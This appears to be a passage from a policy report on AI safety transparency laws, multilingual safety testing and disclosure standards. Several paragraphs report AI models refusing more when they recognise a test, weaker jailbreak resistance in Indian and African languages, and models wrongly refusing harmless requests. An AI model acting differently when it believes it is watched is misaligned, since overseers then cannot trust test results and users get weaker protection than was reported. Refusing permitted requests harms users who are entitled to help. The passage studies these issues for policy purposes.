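Independent scorecards are meant to fill this gap. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics first published in October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that for the first edition they gathered public information on ten companies, scored it against 100 indicators and let the companies contest the scores. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports for the index, some of which disclosed new information.

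The index's average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, Help Net Security reports, with low scores for data sources, computing resources and the effects of models after release. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 2025 edition also appeared before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show the law's effects. The index measures how much a company discloses, so a dangerous model with thorough documentation could score well.

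No published study seems to compare the same labs' model reports before and after the California law, but the evidence on safety frameworks is better.

### Have penalties made promises vaguer?

California's fines for broken commitments give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, comes closest to testing whether companies do this.

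Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the threshold that triggers an action, the strength of the obligation or the consequence of a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

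Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the 12 revisions. xAI published none for the other four, which were all its own. The eight revisions with accounts contained 392 material changes. The accounts properly identified 36 percent of these, named only the general area for another 34 percent and omitted the remaining 30 percent.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to properly identify 70 percent of those changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

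One of Zhu's examples shows how a promise can become harder to check. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. A later version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", so readers no longer have a number to help them judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

But DeepMind made that change before SB 53 took effect, so the company did not yet face fines under it. Zhu's comparison of earlier and later revisions does not clearly support the liability theory either.

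| | Revised before 1 January 2026 | Revised after |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes in revisions with an account | 153 | 239 |
| Share the company did not properly identify | 60 percent | 67 percent |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them, all twelve revisions | 78 percent | 72 percent |

Weakening became slightly less common after the law took effect, whereas one would expect it to become more common if the threat of fines were the main cause. Companies may have started loosening their promises while the bill was still under debate, which would hide the effect. The "before" column for unidentified changes is also based on only three revisions. Zhu makes no causal claim, and nobody seems to have isolated liability as a cause. Other plausible causes are competition and companies finding that an early promise was impractical.

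A weakness of the study is that language models did much of the coding and all the reliability checks, and no second human coded the changes independently. The models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, whose own frameworks are in the sample. The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but less well on whether the company had announced the change. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes that were unannounced.

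The best place to look for an effect of liability would be a document that exists only to satisfy the law, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

### An English test and a Hindi user

A test result describes only the version tested. Suppose an image generator blocks 98 of 100 forbidden requests with its European settings and 70 of 100 with its settings elsewhere. If the company publishes "98 percent" without naming the region, the figure is true but will mislead readers outside Europe. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in January, but their results cannot show how it behaved for users in India. There seems to be no published study comparing how one commercial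 product responds to the same requests sent from the EU, India and the United States.

Safety information can also be hard to compare across languages, even when a company uses the same safeguards everywhere. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* notes that California requires a developer to list the languages its model supports. The required disclosures do not include safety results for each language, so a lab can list Hindi after testing its safeguards mainly in English.

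Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* by giving four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They put one of five notes before each request. The plainest note said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the most explicit said that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. Another model judged all 47,880 answers without seeing the notes.

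An explicit note mentioning a test raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. With the note, the models refused about equally often in both, which implies that without it they refused roughly four points less often in the Indian languages. A lab whose tests were easy for its model to recognise could therefore report that the model was as safe in Tamil as in English while Tamil speakers got weaker protection in ordinary use.

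Real safety tests are rarely labelled as tests, so the explicit note probably exaggerates the effect. But a subtler change also affected refusals, which were 4.6 points higher when a note about logging said that a safety team would review the conversation than when it said that the logs were for improving the product.

Garg and colleagues tested models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and switched off any reasoning modes. The leading labs' products are far more capable and could be better or worse at telling a test from normal use. The automated judge also agreed less with a native speaker in Telugu than in the other languages.

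Government institutes have also found weaknesses outside English. Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise with counterparts in several countries, testing two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models were generally less resistant outside English to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In Telugu, they gave warnings but sometimes still provided part of the harmful instructions. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a fixed adjustment for the language would not work for both.

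A newer Indian framework, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), reports that five open models resisted between 40 and 80 percent of multi-turn jailbreak attempts. All five scores are multiples of 20 percent, so each model may have faced as few as five attempts, and the ranking may be largely due to chance. The differences in factual knowledge look more reliable, with the models' average accuracy across 16 Indian languages ranging from 26.2 to 80.6 percent.

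A high refusal rate can also be misleading, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reviewed harmless requests in South Asian languages and found models refusing them, sometimes in English, and sometimes wrongly claiming that the user had supplied no text. In the study by Garg and colleagues, the explicit note raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9 to 11.3 percent in Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English. A useful comparison between languages therefore needs at least the rate at which a model answers harmful requests and the rate at which it refuses harmless ones.

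### The case for overlapping laws

All these problems concern information that outsiders mostly lacked a few years ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers now commonly publish the results of tests before release. Citing an earlier update to that report, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) states that the number of companies with a published safety framework more than doubled during 2025.

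The new laws probably account for only part of that increase. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, before either the EU's or California's duties began. The laws matter more from now on, because a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework.

Supporters of California's SB 53 argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate early and may leave people exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents the law as a way out of this dilemma because it produces evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the reasoning, and the state gets powers to check their claims. The paper also recommends that California strengthen its outside evaluations and make sure it receives enough information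 about serious incidents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a fair description of the law on its own. The Illinois audit will provide some of the missing verification from 2028, and overlapping reports can provide some of it sooner.

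Suppose a lab tells the AI Office that its model gave novices real help with one step in making a pathogen, but tells the public that it found no significant biological risk. AI Office staff can read both documents and ask why they differ. California could fine the lab for a materially misleading statement, but its officials normally see only the public version, so they would not know about the discrepancy unless the AI Office or an employee told them.

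The laws protect some employees who report a discrepancy in their employer's safety information. As METR explains, California protects staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking SB 53 and tell a government agency, and the AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. The Illinois law doesn't specify who may receive some disclosures, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press. But California's protection covers employees based in the state, and the EU's covers those with contracts under EU law, so an engineer in Bengaluru who noticed the same discrepancy would probably have neither protection.

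Overlap also helps when one authority's rules are too narrow. California's emergency office judged that SB 53 did not require the Hugging Face attack to be reported, but the EU heard about it within days, and the state's attorney general later learned of many other losses of control through consumer law. If there had been only one narrow reporting law, no government might have had a record of any of this.

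### Common forms, standards and recognition

The simplest remedy is for governments to ask for the same information in the same order. In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for incident reports with 29 criteria, covering details such as the harm, the system and the people affected. If governments adopted it, researchers could compare reports about the same event. But a common format would not change which events a company must report. The theft of model weights in the example above would still be missing from California's total, because the company would have no reason to file a report there.

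The G7 has a similar scheme for safety practices. Companies voluntarily answer the same questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their replies. This helps readers find the same topic in each company's answers, and the Transparency Index's 2024 results suggest that companies will disclose new information when they are all asked the same questions. However, companies describe their own practices, and a company that dislikes a question can answer in general terms or decline to take part.

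*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a common report for models that a lab uses internally, designed to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this was safe. Regulators would benefit most, because the internal-use summaries that companies send to the states are confidential.

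International standards could go further by setting how companies measure things. California already requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use such standards, and the November panel wants the state's own standards to refer to national and international ones, CalMatters reports. Agreeing on the content of international standards is harder. The nine schemes that CSIS compared largely agree on how a developer should manage risk but differ on which companies, models, risks and levels of harm they cover. A common standard for writing risk assessments is therefore achievable, but a common definition of catastrophe would require legislatures to change their laws.

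Standards also take years to develop. The EU's standards bodies are writing seven main standards for the AI Act, but only one had been through public consultation by early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The bodies were due to finish by the end of 2026. Even then, the standards will mainly serve high-risk systems and do little to align frontier labs' model reports. Faveri and colleagues propose a five-year plan for governments that leaves cross-border integration to the last two years, by which time the leading labs will have replaced their models many times.

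Governments could instead recognise each other's reports. This would be difficult for model reports, because the EU's are written for officials and California's for the public. If California accepted the EU report in place of its own, officials would get more detail but the public would no longer get a report. The AI Office would lose the detail it needs to challenge a company's reasoning if the EU accepted the Californian report. Recognition would work better for incident reports, because both governments want much the same facts in private.

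Under the provision on Counsel Stack, California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then comply by following the federal rule, even if that rule does not require reports to the state. This would remove duplicate work, but unless the federal agency shared its reports, California's yearly total of incident reports would fall as companies switched, and readers could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. The provision does not cover foreign rules, so an EU incident report could not replace a Californian one.

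The European Commission's proposed single portal would gather reports under the EU's cybersecurity and data-protection laws, so officials could more easily see that two filings concern the same break-in. As proposed, it would not take reports about general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission did not design it to give the public comparable figures.

Audit findings will need their own common rules. An auditor who tests a lab's controls thoroughly may find more faults than one who only reads a lab's documents, which could make the more thoroughly audited lab look worse. California's November panel suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them, instead of letting developers choose their auditors. At a state Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs,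 CalMatters reports. State assignment would reduce that pressure, but results would be comparable only if the auditors also used similar methods.

Some improvements would need no international agreement. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic's mark-up showed all five material changes, but its written explanations did not properly identify two of them. A similarly modest rule could require labs to state the language, region and safeguard settings for each published test result.

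Joint testing by national AI institutes avoids many of these problems because the same people can give several models the same test. According to CSIS, the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 but was not among the ten founding members of the institutes' international network. Its participation would be especially useful for testing in Hindi, Tamil and other languages, where the network would otherwise rely on translated English prompts. But testing depends on access to the models, and in June the American export order interrupted the British institute's evaluation of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
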